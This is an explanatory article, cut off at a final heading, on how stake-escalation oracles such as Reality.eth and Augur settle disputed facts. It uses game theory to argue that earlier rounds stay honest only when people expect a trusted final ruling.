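# The Final Adjudicator in Verification Schemes with Escalating Stakes

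## How a stake-escalation scheme works

A stake-escalation scheme settles a question of fact by making people put money behind their answers. Someone posts an answer with a sum of money. Anyone who disagrees can post a larger sum behind a different answer, and the first person can then respond with a still larger sum. The exchange ends when one side stops raising the stake, or when somebody pays for a ruling from a person, group or procedure whose decision both sides must accept. The people who backed the losing answer then forfeit their money to those who backed the winning one.

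Most working schemes of this kind serve blockchains. A smart contract, which is a program that holds money on a blockchain and pays it out by fixed rules, has no access to outside facts such as who won an election or whether a flight was late. A service that supplies such facts is called an oracle. Hiring someone to research every answer carefully would be expensive, and few answers need it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that people dispute only about 1.5% of proposed answers at UMA, an oracle that the betting site Polymarket uses. Escalation schemes reserve the expensive research for disputed answers and try to charge it to whoever made it necessary.

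### The rules of Reality.eth

Reality.eth, an oracle on the Ethereum blockchain, is a good place to start because its rules are so short. Edgar (2017) published the design under the name Reality Check, and Reality.eth's *White paper* gives the rules in four steps:

1. Someone posts a question. They set a timeout, name an arbitrator, and may attach a reward (a "bounty") for the right answer.
2. Anyone may answer by posting a stake. The clock starts, and if the timeout passes with no further answer, this one becomes final.
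3. Anyone may answer again, with a different answer or the same one, by posting at least double the previous stake. Each new answer restarts the clock.
4. At any point before the answer becomes final, anyone may pay the arbitrator's fee and ask for a ruling. The question freezes until the arbitrator reports, and the arbitrator's answer stands.

A typical timeout is about a day, according to Kleros, a service that recruits juries over the blockchain and acts as an arbitrator for Reality.eth. The first stake can be tiny. Seer, a prediction market that runs on Reality.eth, has a help page called *Report answer* whose example starts with 0.1 DAI, or roughly ten US cents. Twenty doublings would raise that stake above $100,000.

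A *stake* is money that someone posts behind an answer and forfeits if the final ruling goes against it (Reality.eth calls this a "bond"). The *tentative outcome* is the answer that will become final if nobody disputes it in time. A *dispute round* is the fixed period in which anyone may replace the tentative outcome by posting a larger stake. In Reality.eth, a new round therefore begins each time the clock restarts. The *stake schedule* sets how large each stake must be. Much of this vocabulary comes from *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (Williams and Peterson, 2019), which analyses a similar design. Williams and Peterson also use doubling, but note that their results hold for any multiplier above one.

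The white paper works through a question with a bounty of 100 and two possible answers, here Yes and No. Yes is right.

| Move | Who | Answer | Stake | Where the stake goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Yes | 1 | Back to Alice |
| 2 | Bob | No | 2 | To Alice |
| 3 | Alice | Yes | 4 | Back to Alice |
| 4 | Bob | No | 8 | To Charlie |
| 5 | Charlie | Yes | 16 | Back to Charlie, less 4 for Alice |
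| 6 | Dave | No | 32 | To Charlie |
| 7 | Charlie | Yes | 64 | Back to Charlie |

Nobody responds to Charlie's stake of 64 before the timeout, so Yes becomes final. Each losing stake goes to the next person who gave the winning answer. Alice staked 5 and receives 11, made up of her own 5, Bob's first 2, and 4 from Charlie, for a gain of 6. Charlie gets back the 80 he staked, collects 40 from Bob and Dave, pays Alice her 4, and receives the bounty of 100, for a gain of 136. Bob loses 10 and Dave loses 32. Total gains exceed total losses by 100, the amount of the asker's bounty.

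Charlie pays Alice 4 because the scheme needs both people who know the answer and people who have the money to defend it. Alice knew the answer early but may not have had 16 to spare. Charlie could copy her answer, but he then owed her a sum equal to her last stake on it. Even after that payment, he makes a profit of 36 on the 80 he staked, excluding the bounty. Newer versions of Reality.eth reduce these figures slightly. According to Kleros, since version 2.1 the system has destroyed 2.5% of the stakes that winners claim, except the last one, which would come to about 1.6 here.

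### What people who post stakes are betting on

The white paper marks Yes as the right answer in its example, but the contract that makes the payments cannot check this. It pays whoever agrees with the final answer. Suppose Dave had responded with 128 on No and nobody had replied. Under the same rules, Dave would have made a profit of 172 and Bob 13, while Alice would have lost 5 and Charlie 80.

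The arbitrator can save Charlie from that result. Instead of finding 256 to answer Dave's 128, Charlie can pay for a ruling. If the arbitrator's fee is 50 and the ruling is Yes, he receives Dave's 128 and comes out 78 ahead on the call. Dave should have foreseen this. His 128 can only pay off if the arbitrator would rule for No, or if nobody pays for a ruling. This is why the white paper describes people who post stakes as "ultimately betting" that the arbitrator would decide in their favour if the stakes climbed high enough for someone to ask. That applies to Alice's stake of 1 as much as to Charlie's 64. Her answer is safe to give because she expects an arbitrator to agree with it, and expects others to expect the same.

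Reality.eth acknowledges that escalating stakes do not solve the problem of getting true information onto a blockchain. They leave that problem to an arbitrator the user chooses, but they allow the arbitrator to be slow and expensive while ordinary questions stay cheap and quick to resolve.

They are also supposed to pass the cost of arbitration on to "untruthful" participants. Whoever requests the ruling pays the fee up front, and the stakes are used to shift that cost. If the ruling overturns the tentative outcome, the requester receives the last stake, so the liar in effect pays for the ruling. If the ruling confirms the tentative outcome, the requester is not reimbursed, which is fair if the requester was wrong.

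So the untruthful party bears the cost only if the arbitrator rules correctly and the last stake is larger than the fee. Reality.eth's *Arbitrators*, a guide for people who want to provide rulings, says participants will usually meet the second condition themselves by waiting to call the arbitrator until the stake they hope to win exceeds the fee, so arbitrators can charge enough for thorough work. In the example, a fee of 50 was worth paying to win Dave's 128, but it would have exceeded his earlier stake of 32. The first condition has no such safeguard. The white paper rightly puts "untruthful" in quotation marks, because whoever the arbitrator rules against pays, whether or not they were truthful.

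If the arbitrator overturns the last answer in favour of one given earlier with a smaller stake, Reality.eth tells arbitrators not to reward the earlier answerer, though doing so may seem fair. The earlier account might belong to the liar, who could post the true answer with a small stake from one account and the false answer with a large stake from another, then recover through the first what he lost through the second. Lying stays costly only if the money goes to the person who paid for the ruling.

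### Four kinds of final adjudicator

The *final adjudicator* is the person, group or procedure whose ruling ends the dispute and cannot be challenged within the scheme. There are four main kinds.

*Augur* (2015), a white paper for a prediction market, describes a *fork*, in which a large enough dispute splits the market's own token into one version per answer and holders must choose a version. Token holders or jurors can instead vote, as at UMA and Kleros, where the rules reward people for predicting what the majority will say. Hochgürtel (2026) bases her argument that such rulings are not arbitration on this feature. If the dispute is about a computation, the adjudicator can recompute it, and Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* describes a way to narrow the disagreement until only a single step needs checking. Human experts can also examine the evidence and decide, as Kota proposes for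 questions on which several AI models disagree.

### Reasoning back from the last move

The claim that Alice's small stake depends on a ruling that never happens is about foresight, and game theory has two standard tools for analyzing foresight.

*Backward induction* means solving a game from its last move to its first, assuming that each player foresees the later moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates it with two prisoners who agree to stay silent and then choose in turn. The second prisoner gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the first does. The first foresees this and confesses too.

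A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody would gain by deviating alone at any point the game could reach, including points that play never actually reaches. An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires only that nobody would gain by deviating alone in the game as a whole. Suppose an honest onlooker threatens to call a $20,000 adjudicator over any lie, even one with only $10 at stake. If would-be liars believe her, they stay honest, the threat costs her nothing, and nobody has a reason to change strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it is not subgame-perfect, because if someone did lie over $10, she would have to spend $20,000 to win $10, so she would not carry out the threat.

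In a stake-escalation scheme, the ruling is the last move, so the value of every earlier move depends on what players expect the ruling to be. This dependence can also undermine honesty. If players have no reason to be truthful in the last round, they lose their reason in the round before it, and so on back to the opening answer, a process called *unravelling*.

Both tools require players to know everything relevant to the game and use all of it. There is also a well-known puzzle about positions that rational players should never reach. If theory predicts that nobody would dispute a true answer, it is unclear what Charlie should conclude when Dave disputes one with 32. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual reply, from the economist Reinhard Selten, which is that players allow for a small chance that others will do something they did not intend. A stranger might also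 have misjudged the question or have something to gain beyond the stakes.

### A running example

For example, suppose the true answer to a question is Yes, and a liar wants No to become final. The first answerer stakes $10, and each later stake is double the one before.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudication cost (C) | What one use of the final adjudicator costs in fees, time and disruption | $20,000 |
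| Outside prize (V) | What the liar gains outside the scheme if the false answer becomes final | $1 million |
| Return on stake (a) | The profit of a winning disputer as a share of what that disputer staked | 50% |
| Final stake (B) | The last stake before someone calls the final adjudicator | Depends on when someone calls |
| Error rate (e) | The probability that the final adjudicator rules for the false answer in a case that reaches it | Zero to begin with |

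For simplicity, the caller pays the whole $20,000 as a fee. Because each stake is double the last, a disputer who posts $20 against a $10 lie stands to win the $10, a return of 50%. The twelfth stake, $20,480, is the first to exceed the adjudication cost, and it brings the two sides' combined stakes to $40,950. The eighteenth, $1,310,720, is the first to exceed the outside prize.

An outside prize of $1 million is plausible, because other contracts pay out on an oracle's answers. Williams and Peterson count every losing bet that a false answer would turn into a winning one as part of the temptation to lie. This includes side bets placed elsewhere in other currencies, which the oracle's operator may never see. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) reported that people traded more than $60 million on a single Polymarket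 question, whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by the end of May 2026. After two disputes, the answer went to a vote of UMA's token holders. The trading volume gives an idea of how much money can depend on one answer, though it is not the amount one liar could win.

The final adjudicator affects whether anyone can rely on an answer backed by a $10 stake when $1 million depends on it. Reality.eth allows questions with no arbitrator, and on those the side that can muster the most tokens prevails, whether or not its answer is true. If a scheme has an adjudicator but reaching it costs too much, honest people will let lies stand, while too low a cost invites *griefing*, where someone spends money to impose cost or delay on others without trying to win the dispute. Reliability also depends on what happens when the ruling is wrong or somebody has bought it. The *cost of corruption*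 is the least an attacker must spend to make the final adjudicator rule falsely, and a liar with $1 million to gain can afford to spend a lot.

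## Why escalation fails without a final ruling

When a Reality.eth question has no arbitrator, lying still gets more expensive with every round. But telling the truth gets more expensive at the same rate. The argument that escalation alone gives honesty no advantage has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who post stakes care only about money.
2. Without a ruling, the scheme pays whoever backed the answer left standing at the end.
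3. Outside bets pay out on that same answer.
4. Therefore nobody's payoff depends on which answer is true, and nothing in the scheme favours the true one.

Premises 2 and 3 describe how these schemes work. Premise 1 is an assumption about people, and the best reply to the argument is to deny it. The conclusion's practical effect depends on whether people know which round will be last.

### A fixed number of rounds

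Suppose the scheme allows three rounds and the last answer wins. As in the running example, Yes is true and a liar wants No. He can post $10 on No in round one, an honest disputer can post $20 on Yes in round two, and the liar can post $40 on No in round three. The winner gets their stakes back and takes the loser's. The table starts from the last round and works backwards, leaving out the liar's outside prize of $1 million.

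| Round | Player | If they stake | If they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Liar | Gains $20 | Loses $10 |
| 2 | Honest disputer | Loses $20 | Loses nothing |
| 1 | Liar | Loses nothing, and No becomes final | Loses nothing, but No does not become final |

Without a final ruling, the scheme unravels from the last round back to the first. In round three nobody can counter the liar's $40 stake, so he recovers his $50 and takes the disputer's $20. The disputer foresees this in round two and doesn't stake her $20. The liar expects this in round one, so he stakes $10 on a lie that becomes final unopposed and earns him $1 million.

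These calculations would be the same if No were true, and the stakes would then protect a true answer. A fourth round would reverse the result, because the honest disputer could then answer $40 with $80 and win $50, so the liar would never start. But anyone may post a stake, so a liar who knows which round is last can wait until then to post one.

*A simple case of rationality of escalation* (Lescanne, 2013) analyses an even simpler game with the same structure. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Whoever stops gets 0 and the other gets 1. If the game ends after a fixed number of turns, and continuing on the last turn earns the 1, whoever has the last turn can win by always continuing. Ending the game one turn earlier gives the win to the other player.

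Williams and Peterson's design also limits the number of rounds, but a large enough stake triggers a fork. The last person to post a stake then has to worry about the ruling.

### Open-ended rounds

Reality.eth has no fixed last round, so backward induction has no last move to start from. But a symmetry argument shows that the truth still has no advantage.

Suppose there is an equilibrium in which people always settle on the true answer. They follow one plan when Yes is true (the Yes-plan) and another when No is true (the No-plan). Each plan is an equilibrium because nobody can make more money by being the only one to deviate. That depends only on the stakes, payouts and final answer, so each plan would still be an equilibrium if the other answer were true. People could therefore follow the No-plan when Yes is true and the Yes-plan when No is true, and still nobody would gain by deviating.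 This means that every equilibrium that always produces true answers has a counterpart that always produces false ones and pays the same.

*Epistemological Mechanism Design* (Matsushima and Noda, 2020) argues that if people care only about money, and this is common knowledge, the set of equilibria is the same whatever the truth is. The argument holds even if the rules treat Yes and No differently. It also holds if the liar has an outside bet on No, because the bet pays him $1 million if No becomes final, whether or not No is true.

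*The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) describes the same problem in a voting scheme that pays people for agreeing with the majority. In one scenario the truth is B, most people honestly report B, and 20% are attackers or have taken bribes. In the other the truth is A, but 80% are attackers or have taken bribes to report B. Both scenarios put the same votes on the blockchain, so no rule that uses only those votes can treat them differently. Buterin's remedy is to let users, who can see for themselves what is true, choose between two copies of the system.

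The twin also appears when people have only imperfect evidence. Economists and computer scientists have studied this case as *peer prediction*, which means paying people according to how their reports compare with other people's. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, consider equilibria in which everyone relabels their evidence in the same way, such as reporting "bad" whenever they see "good". They prove that such equilibria exist in every non-trivial scheme of this type, and that for each one there is a setting where it pays at least as well as honesty. They also design a scheme in which honesty pays strictly more than every other symmetric equilibrium (one where everyone uses the same strategy) except the relabelled ones.

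It is hard to do better than that. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) proves that if the designer knows nothing about how often each kind of evidence occurs, honesty cannot be the unique best equilibrium. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) makes the same exception for designers with prior knowledge. If a designer knew that 90% of questions of some type resolve to Yes, they could detect lying from a long run of answers that were 90% No, but not from the answer to a single disputed question.

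Williams and Peterson leave open whether any mechanism could make honesty the only equilibrium when the players know the truth but the smart contract has no access to it. If every payoff is purely financial and independent of the truth, the symmetry argument shows that none can. This result doesn't apply to their own model, which assumes that the people who ask questions benefit from true answers.

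### The dollar auction

The symmetry argument shows that lying can be an equilibrium, but it doesn't show how people would behave once a fight started. The closest well-known model is the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik introduced in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) describes a point in the bidding where A has bid 95 cents and B has bid $1. If A quits, she loses 95 cents. If she bids $1.05 and wins, she loses only 5 cents. B then faces the same choice, so the bidding can continue past a dollar.

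People in a stake-escalation scheme have a similar reason to continue. Suppose the stakes in the running example have reached $80, so that the liar has posted $50 in total and the disputer $100. The liar can stop and lose $50, or he can post another $160. If he posts it and the disputer gives up, he wins $100. If she responds and he then stops, he loses $210. Ignoring the outside prize, he should post the $160 if he thinks the chance that she will give up is above 160/310, or about 52%. On her next turn, she should continue if she thinks the chance that he will give up is above about 51%. Each of them therefore decides by guessing how stubborn the other is, and the truth of the claim doesn't affect the decision.

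The outside prize makes the contest lopsided. With $1 million to gain, the liar should continue if he sees even a 1 in 6,000 chance that his opponent will give up. Together, the people who would lose bets if No became final may have just as much at stake, but each has only a part of it.

There are several theories of where a dollar auction ends. In the equilibrium described in *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2022), only two bidders stay active. In each round the trailing bidder raises with probability 1 − 2δ/v, where δ is the size of each raise and v is the value of the prize. For a one-dollar prize and five-cent raises, this is 90%. Raising and quitting have the same expected payoff for the trailing bidder, so chance decides who wins. Their earlier paper, *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (2017), shows that no equilibrium brings in more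 on average than the prize is worth, contrary to Shubik's conjecture. Some auctions can still bring in far more.

Lescanne (2011), in *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games*, goes further and argues that rational bidders could continue forever. Earlier authors had assumed that bidders have limited money, found by backward induction that both should give up at once, and applied this result to the unlimited game. Lescanne shows that it doesn't hold when there is no last round, because if Bob is always going to give up, Alice should bid. In the two equilibria he finds instead, one bidder always continues and the other always stops. He checked this with a computer proof assistant, and reports that he believed the opposite until he failed to prove it.

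So Alice and Bob can each reasonably bid on any of their turns because they expect the other to stop. If both keep thinking this way, the auction never ends.

This is a weak sense of "rational". Each bidder's plan belongs to some equilibrium, but not the same one, and each bidder keeps wrongly predicting that the other will stop. One might expect Alice to notice by the twentieth round that Bob isn't stopping. Lescanne accepts that this criticism has some force for the dollar auction and responds with his stop-or-continue game. With no fixed end, that game has infinitely many equilibria, including ones in which Bob continues many times before he stops, so Alice can infer little from his past moves about what he will do next. If this happened in an oracle, the question would never get an answer and both sides' money would stay locked up.

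### Limited budgets

Nobody has unlimited money, so there is still a last round. Suppose an honest answerer has $1,000, a liar has $2,000, and both know it. She opens with $10 on Yes, he replies with $20 on No, and the stakes keep doubling. By the time she has posted $10, $40, $160 and $640, she has staked $850. He replies with $1,280, for a total of $1,700, and she can't afford the next stake of $2,560. She loses all $850. If she foresees this, she won't post the $40, and she may not answer at all. A liar with twice her money can always reply to her, because each of his stakes is double the one it answers.

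Reality.eth's rule makes the contest less predictable because it lets people post more than double the previous stake. A liar with $500 can beat an honest answerer with $1,000 by staking all $500 against her opening $10. She would need $1,000 to reply but has only $990 left. So the richer side is sure to win only if it still has at least twice the other side's money after posting any opening stake. Otherwise, the winner may be whoever first posts a stake that the other side can't afford to double.

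*Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2025) gives a related result for auctions in which everybody pays their bid, win or lose. For two bidders with limited budgets who bid once, at the same time, it finds equilibria in which the stronger bidder expects a profit and the weaker one expects none.

In their own analysis, Williams and Peterson assume that nobody has a budget limit. This assumption is more plausible when a scheme has a reliable ruling, because an honest person who runs out of money can hope that strangers will take over her side for the profit, as Charlie did for Alice. Without a ruling, strangers who want to make money should join whichever side they expect to outlast the other, which may well be the liar's.

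### The Operator protocol

Some designers think they can avoid a final adjudicator by making every ruling open to dispute. In *Operator*, Shi and Joo (2025) propose such a scheme for checking work that AI agents do for one another. An agent posts a stake and submits a result, which anyone can challenge within a set period by posting their own stake. The network then picks one or more verifiers, who also have money at stake, to rule on the dispute. Anyone can challenge that ruling too, which sends the dispute to a new verifier. This continues until a result or ruling survives a full period without a challenge.

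Shi and Joo's central condition is that the stake must be greater than the cost of a challenge divided by the probability of an error. If a challenge costs $50 and there is a 10% chance that the result is wrong, the stake must be above $500. A challenger who could win a $600 stake would expect to gain $10 (10% of $600, minus the $50 cost). If the chance of an error were 1%, the stake would have to be above $5,000. For tasks where people see little chance of finding an error, they suggest paying challengers to investigate, regardless of whether the challengers expect a profit.

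A challenger wins when the verifiers agree that there is an error and their ruling stands, but the calculation assumes that she wins whenever there is an error. Suppose the result is certainly wrong and carries a $600 stake. By the formula, a challenge should make $550. But if everyone expects the verifiers to uphold the result, and expects later verifiers to overturn anyone who doesn't, the challenger loses $50 plus any stake of her own. A verifier who rules truthfully also loses money because the next one will overturn her, so the problem of the lying twin recurs at every level of appeal.

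Shi and Joo rule this out with the word "verifiable". They say that any verifiable incorrect result gives challengers a profitable opportunity, and that verifiers do best to rule correctly "whenever verification is possible". They also assume that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate an error at finite cost. But a demonstration settles the dispute only if it convinces a person or procedure whose ruling is final, and that is the final adjudicator. Without one, the challenger has only persuaded another verifier, whose ruling can also be challenged. Shi and Joo therefore claim too much when they call truth-telling "strictly dominant", meaning the best choice whatever anyone else does, because an agent with a correct result loses its stake if the verifiers keep ruling against it.

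Two of their examples differ in how easily a dispute could be settled. For contributions to open-source software, they propose an explicit verification script, which anyone can run to see whether the code passes. They also propose using the protocol to judge whether an agent has picked a good set of software tools. A challenger might complain that the list omits a good option or includes an outdated one, and probably only somebody's opinion could settle that.

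Shi and Joo seem to recognise at least part of the problem. They tell users to restrict the protocol to tasks where errors are practical to demonstrate, and to choose verifiers diverse enough that they don't all share a belief that hides errors. They also suggest that disputes can escalate to a "higher-security layer" when local verification reaches its limits. Such a layer is a final adjudicator. They compare this arrangement to optimistic rollups, which are cheaper blockchains that rely on Ethereum to settle their disputes.

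The protocol's proponents expect it to get stronger as AI improves, because checking will take fewer resources and errors will be easier to find. That would make their condition easier to satisfy, but it wouldn't change who decides whether a challenger is right.

### Could people simply expect honesty?

A defender of pure escalation can accept that the lying twin exists but deny that anyone would play it. People have to agree on a lie to tell it together, but they can all tell the truth just by looking at the world and expecting others to do the same. Game theorists call an answer that stands out in this way a focal point, or Schelling point. Kong and Schoenebeck defend their own scheme similarly, saying that the relabelled equilibria are unnatural and risky because they require extreme coordination.

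Matsushima and Noda turn this intuition into a theorem by dropping the premise that everyone is known to care only about money. In their scheme, each person reports a probability for each answer and pays a penalty that grows with the squared distance between their report and other people's. Suppose two people both know that Yes is true, and each has a probability *q* of being honest, meaning that they feel at least slightly bad about profiting from a lie. Selfish people report a probability *s* for Yes, and honest people report *h*. A selfish person does best by matching the report they expect on average, so *s* = *qh* + (1 − *q*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* = *h*. The average is then also *h*, but an honest person wants to report more than the average unless they are already at 100%. So both *h* and *s* must be 100%.

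The honest people can be very rare and their discomfort with lying very small. The result holds even if everyone is selfish and knows that everyone is selfish, as long as this isn't common knowledge, so that somewhere in the chain of beliefs about beliefs it remains possible that someone is honest. Matsushima and Noda cite a review of 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants, which found that people gave up a large part of what they could have gained by lying.

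This is a serious reply, but it doesn't carry over easily to stake escalation. The theorem requires that people can make their reports slightly more honest, but someone disputing a false answer has to switch from No to Yes and double the stake. A slight discomfort about lying isn't enough to make them accept a $20,000 loss. In *Mechanism Design with Blockchain Enforcement* (2020), Matsushima and Noda apply a similar idea to a "digital court" in which the parties to an agreement judge one another. They allow for adversaries who prefer to give false reports, and the court reaches the right verdict in equilibrium only if honest people are more likely to be present than adversaries. A large outside prize, such as the $1 million a liar could gain here, gives people a reason to behave like adversaries.

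Focal points are also weaker when people can talk. Williams and Peterson point out that the idea comes from games where players cannot communicate fully or cannot make binding deals, whereas blockchain users can discuss a lie on Reddit and use a smart contract to commit to it. Buterin describes an attacker who convinces each participant that all the others have already agreed to go along with an attack. If they believe it, going along becomes the profitable choice, and the attacker may not have to pay anything.

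Something other than the truth may be easier to agree on. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) use the example of students who grade one another's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but its length and number of grammatical mistakes are visible at a glance, so students can match each other's grades by using those instead. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that for any scheme that pays people only by comparing their reports, and that works without knowing in advance how the evidence is distributed, there are settings where everyone does better by coordinating on something other than the truth. They also report that people answered honestly in some earlier experiments but settled on uninformative answers in another.

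Their solution is to have a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, grade a random share of the essays. The scheme rewards students for agreeing with the assistant on those essays and gives them a flat reward for the rest. Honest grading can then be a student's best choice whatever the other students do.

Anyone who appeals to expected honesty therefore concedes that the stakes reward agreeing with the eventual winner rather than telling the truth, and that people stay honest only while they believe honesty will win. That belief may be reasonable for a $10 question that nobody has a reason to corrupt. But when $1 million depends on the answer, a liar will spend money to change that belief. Williams and Peterson instead end the scheme with a ruling, and prove that if people expect the ruling to be honest, truthful play is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the earlier rounds.

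## How a trusted final ruling makes earlier rounds honest

Williams and Peterson start with an oracle that allows one dispute before the final ruling, then extend the dispute over many rounds. In both designs, the final adjudicator is a fork. In their argument about the earlier rounds, they assume that people expect the fork to reach the true answer. Why it would do so is a separate question.

### One dispute, then a ruling

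In the simpler oracle, the person who asks the question also proposes an answer and stakes money on it. Suppose he stakes $10 on No when the correct answer is Yes. During a single dispute round, anyone may stake $20 on a different answer. If nobody does, No becomes final and he gets his $10 back. If somebody does, the question goes straight to the final adjudicator, and whoever backed the winning answer takes the losing stake.

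The disputer moves last. If the tentative outcome is No, she expects to win the ruling and collect $10 by staking $20 on Yes, so she disputes. If the tentative outcome is Yes, staking $20 on No would lose her the $20, so she doesn't dispute. The asker can foresee both responses. He tells the truth because lying would cost him $10 and honesty costs him nothing.

By Theorem 5, if people expect an honest ruling, there is only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. In it, the first answer is true and nobody disputes it, but someone would have disputed a false one. The size of the outside prize makes no difference, because the liar collects his $1 million only if No becomes final, and a dispute always prevents that.

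This design has a weakness: anyone can force a $20,000 ruling by staking $10 on a false answer. Williams and Peterson suggest that a rival oracle might do this to drive users away. Requiring a first stake of $20,000 would make the attack expensive, but few honest people could then afford to use the oracle. Williams and Peterson also consider keeping the first stake small and making the disputer's stake much larger. But if disputing a $10 answer required a $100,000 stake, a successful disputer would earn only 0.01% on it, and they doubt that anyone would lock up money for that return.

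### Many rounds

They solve this by letting the stakes double from $10 to $20, $40 and so on. The ruling comes automatically once a stake reaches a threshold the designers choose in advance. With a threshold of $20,000, the $20,480 stake posted in the eleventh dispute round triggers the ruling. Winners get their stakes back plus 40%, and the oracle destroys the rest of the losing stakes.

The threshold sets a last round from which backward induction can start. *Augur* proves a similar limit for its own market, where a question can go through at most 20 dispute rounds before it settles or causes a fork. This process can be slow because each dispute window lasts a week, according to Augur's *Market Resolution Explained*.

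Theorem 6 has three conditions:

- People expect an honest final ruling.
- It is common knowledge among token holders that at least one of them has not staked on a false answer.
- The return on stake, *a*, is more than 0 and less than ½.

If these hold, there is again only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. In every round, someone would dispute a false tentative outcome, and nobody would dispute a true one. The first answer is true, so nobody ever calls the final adjudicator.

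The proof works backwards from round eleven. The table shows how much disputing adds to a token holder's winnings or losses, at a 40% return.

| Round | Tentative outcome | Stake needed | Result of disputing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Yes (true) | $20,480 | Loses $20,480 |
| Last | No (false) | $20,480 | Gains $8,192 |
| First | Yes (true) | $20 | Loses at least $4 |
| First | No (false) | $20 | Gains $8 |

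In the last round, any dispute leads to a ruling for Yes, so a token holder who disputes Yes loses $20,480, no matter how much they staked before.

If the tentative outcome is No, her earlier stakes matter. Let *T* be what she has already staked on the truth, *F* what she has staked on the false answer, and *q* the chance that someone else will dispute if she doesn't. With a first stake of *d* and a last round *m*, the stake she needs is 2^*m*·*d*, and her payoffs are:

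- If she disputes: *aT* − *F* + *a*·2^*m*·*d*
- If she stays out: *q*(*aT* − *F*) + (1 − *q*)(*aF* − *T*)

For someone who has never backed the false answer, *F* is zero. Staying out then earns her at most *aT*, while disputing earns her *aT* plus $8,192, so she should dispute no matter what she expects other people to do.

Williams and Peterson argue that the final adjudicator gives even a liar a reason to dispute his own lie, so the scheme doesn't rest entirely on her. Everyone knows she exists, and so knows the lie will fail, which means the liar would rather dispute it himself than leave that to someone else. If he posted every stake on No, he has put in $13,650 by the last round, and he loses all of it if someone else disputes. If he disputes first by staking $20,480 on Yes, he wins $8,192 and cuts his loss to $5,458.

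To extend this result to earlier rounds by induction, we assume that from some round onwards, true tentative outcomes stand and someone disputes false ones. In the round before, a person who disputes a false outcome makes the truth the tentative outcome, which stands, so she collects her 40%. A person who disputes a true outcome loses her stake, because someone will overturn her answer in the next round. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the opening answer, so the liar doesn't post even his first $10.

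### Why the return must stay below half

A disputer can make money by disputing a true answer only if she backs the false answer and then corrects it herself, collecting the reward for the correction.

Suppose the tentative outcome is Yes, backed by $10, and Yes is the true answer. A participant stakes $20 on No, then $40 on Yes in the next round. If winning stakes return 40%, she wins $16 on the second stake and loses $20 on the first, so she is $4 down. At a 60% return she would win $24 and come out $4 ahead, so disputing true answers would be profitable. With stakes of $10,240 and $20,480, she would make $2,048. In general, if the return is *a*, the second stake earns 2*a* times the first, so she loses money only if *a* is below ½. At exactly ½ she breaks even, and someone with enough capital could push any question up to the final adjudicator for free.

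The return must also be above zero, or nobody gains by disputing a lie. Williams and Peterson say that any return between these limits works and choose 40%, which is also the highest return the losing stakes can always cover. For example, after stakes of $10 on Yes, $20 on No and a final $40 on Yes, the winning side has staked $50 and can share only the losing $20, a return of 40%.

### If people expect a false ruling

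The result depends mostly on the first premise. Suppose everyone expects the final adjudicator to rule for No although Yes is true. In the last round, staking $20,480 on No now gains $8,192, and staking it on Yes loses the whole sum. The rest of the proof still holds with the two answers swapped, provided that someone is known not to have backed Yes. In the unique equilibrium, the first answer is then false and nobody disputes it. The early rounds therefore reproduce whatever ruling people expect, and they are honest when people expect an honest ruling. If the ruling is merely unreliable, the outcome falls somewhere between these two cases.

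A fork might favour a liar. A contributor to the forum thread *Against proof of stake for [zk/op]rollup leader election* points out that when Augur splits, the outside currency locked in its existing markets goes to whichever version attracts more of Augur's token, REP. If a liar moves more REP into his version than everyone else moves into the honest one, he takes that money even if users then shun his version.

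Williams and Peterson accept that honesty is only one of several equilibria in the fork itself, so the uniqueness in Theorems 5 and 6 depends on people already expecting the honest one. Because a scheme can impose only a limited penalty on a liar whose potential gains are unlimited, outside bets could outweigh any penalty. When a peer reviewer raised this objection, Williams and Peterson agreed, and said that all public oracles share this limitation.

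### If nobody is clearly on the side of the truth

The second premise is needed whenever the tentative outcome is false, because the proof relies on someone for whom disputing is always best. But having no stake on No is not quite enough to make a person want to dispute it, because the payoffs in the proof of Theorem 6 include only stakes, and a token holder may also have bet on the question elsewhere. Suppose only three token holders are paying attention, and each will win $1,000 in a prediction market if No becomes final. None has staked on No, so the premise holds. But disputing a $10 stake on No would earn one of them $8 and cost her the $1,000. Each can sensibly stay silent as long as she expects the other two to do the same.

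The prediction that the liar won't try also depends on everyone knowing that an honest disputer exists. If he has any doubt, staking $10 to win $1 million is worthwhile when the chance that nobody disputes is better than about 1 in 100,000. An honest disputer who does exist will still correct him, so the final answer may well be true even if he lies.

### If money runs out

The assumption of unlimited budgets matters even when people expect an honest ruling. Suppose the liar has just put $10,240 on No, and the richest honest participant has $15,000 left. She can't post $20,480, so No becomes final without reaching the adjudicator, who would have ruled for Yes. The proof then fails in the last round, and a liar who foresees this has a reason to start lying.

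According to Augur's *Phase 1*, people in the escalation game stake against an attacker until one side runs out of capital or the fork begins, so a dispute can end before the fork. Strangers may step in for the 40% return, but only if they hear about the dispute in time and can see which side is right.

### If checking costs something

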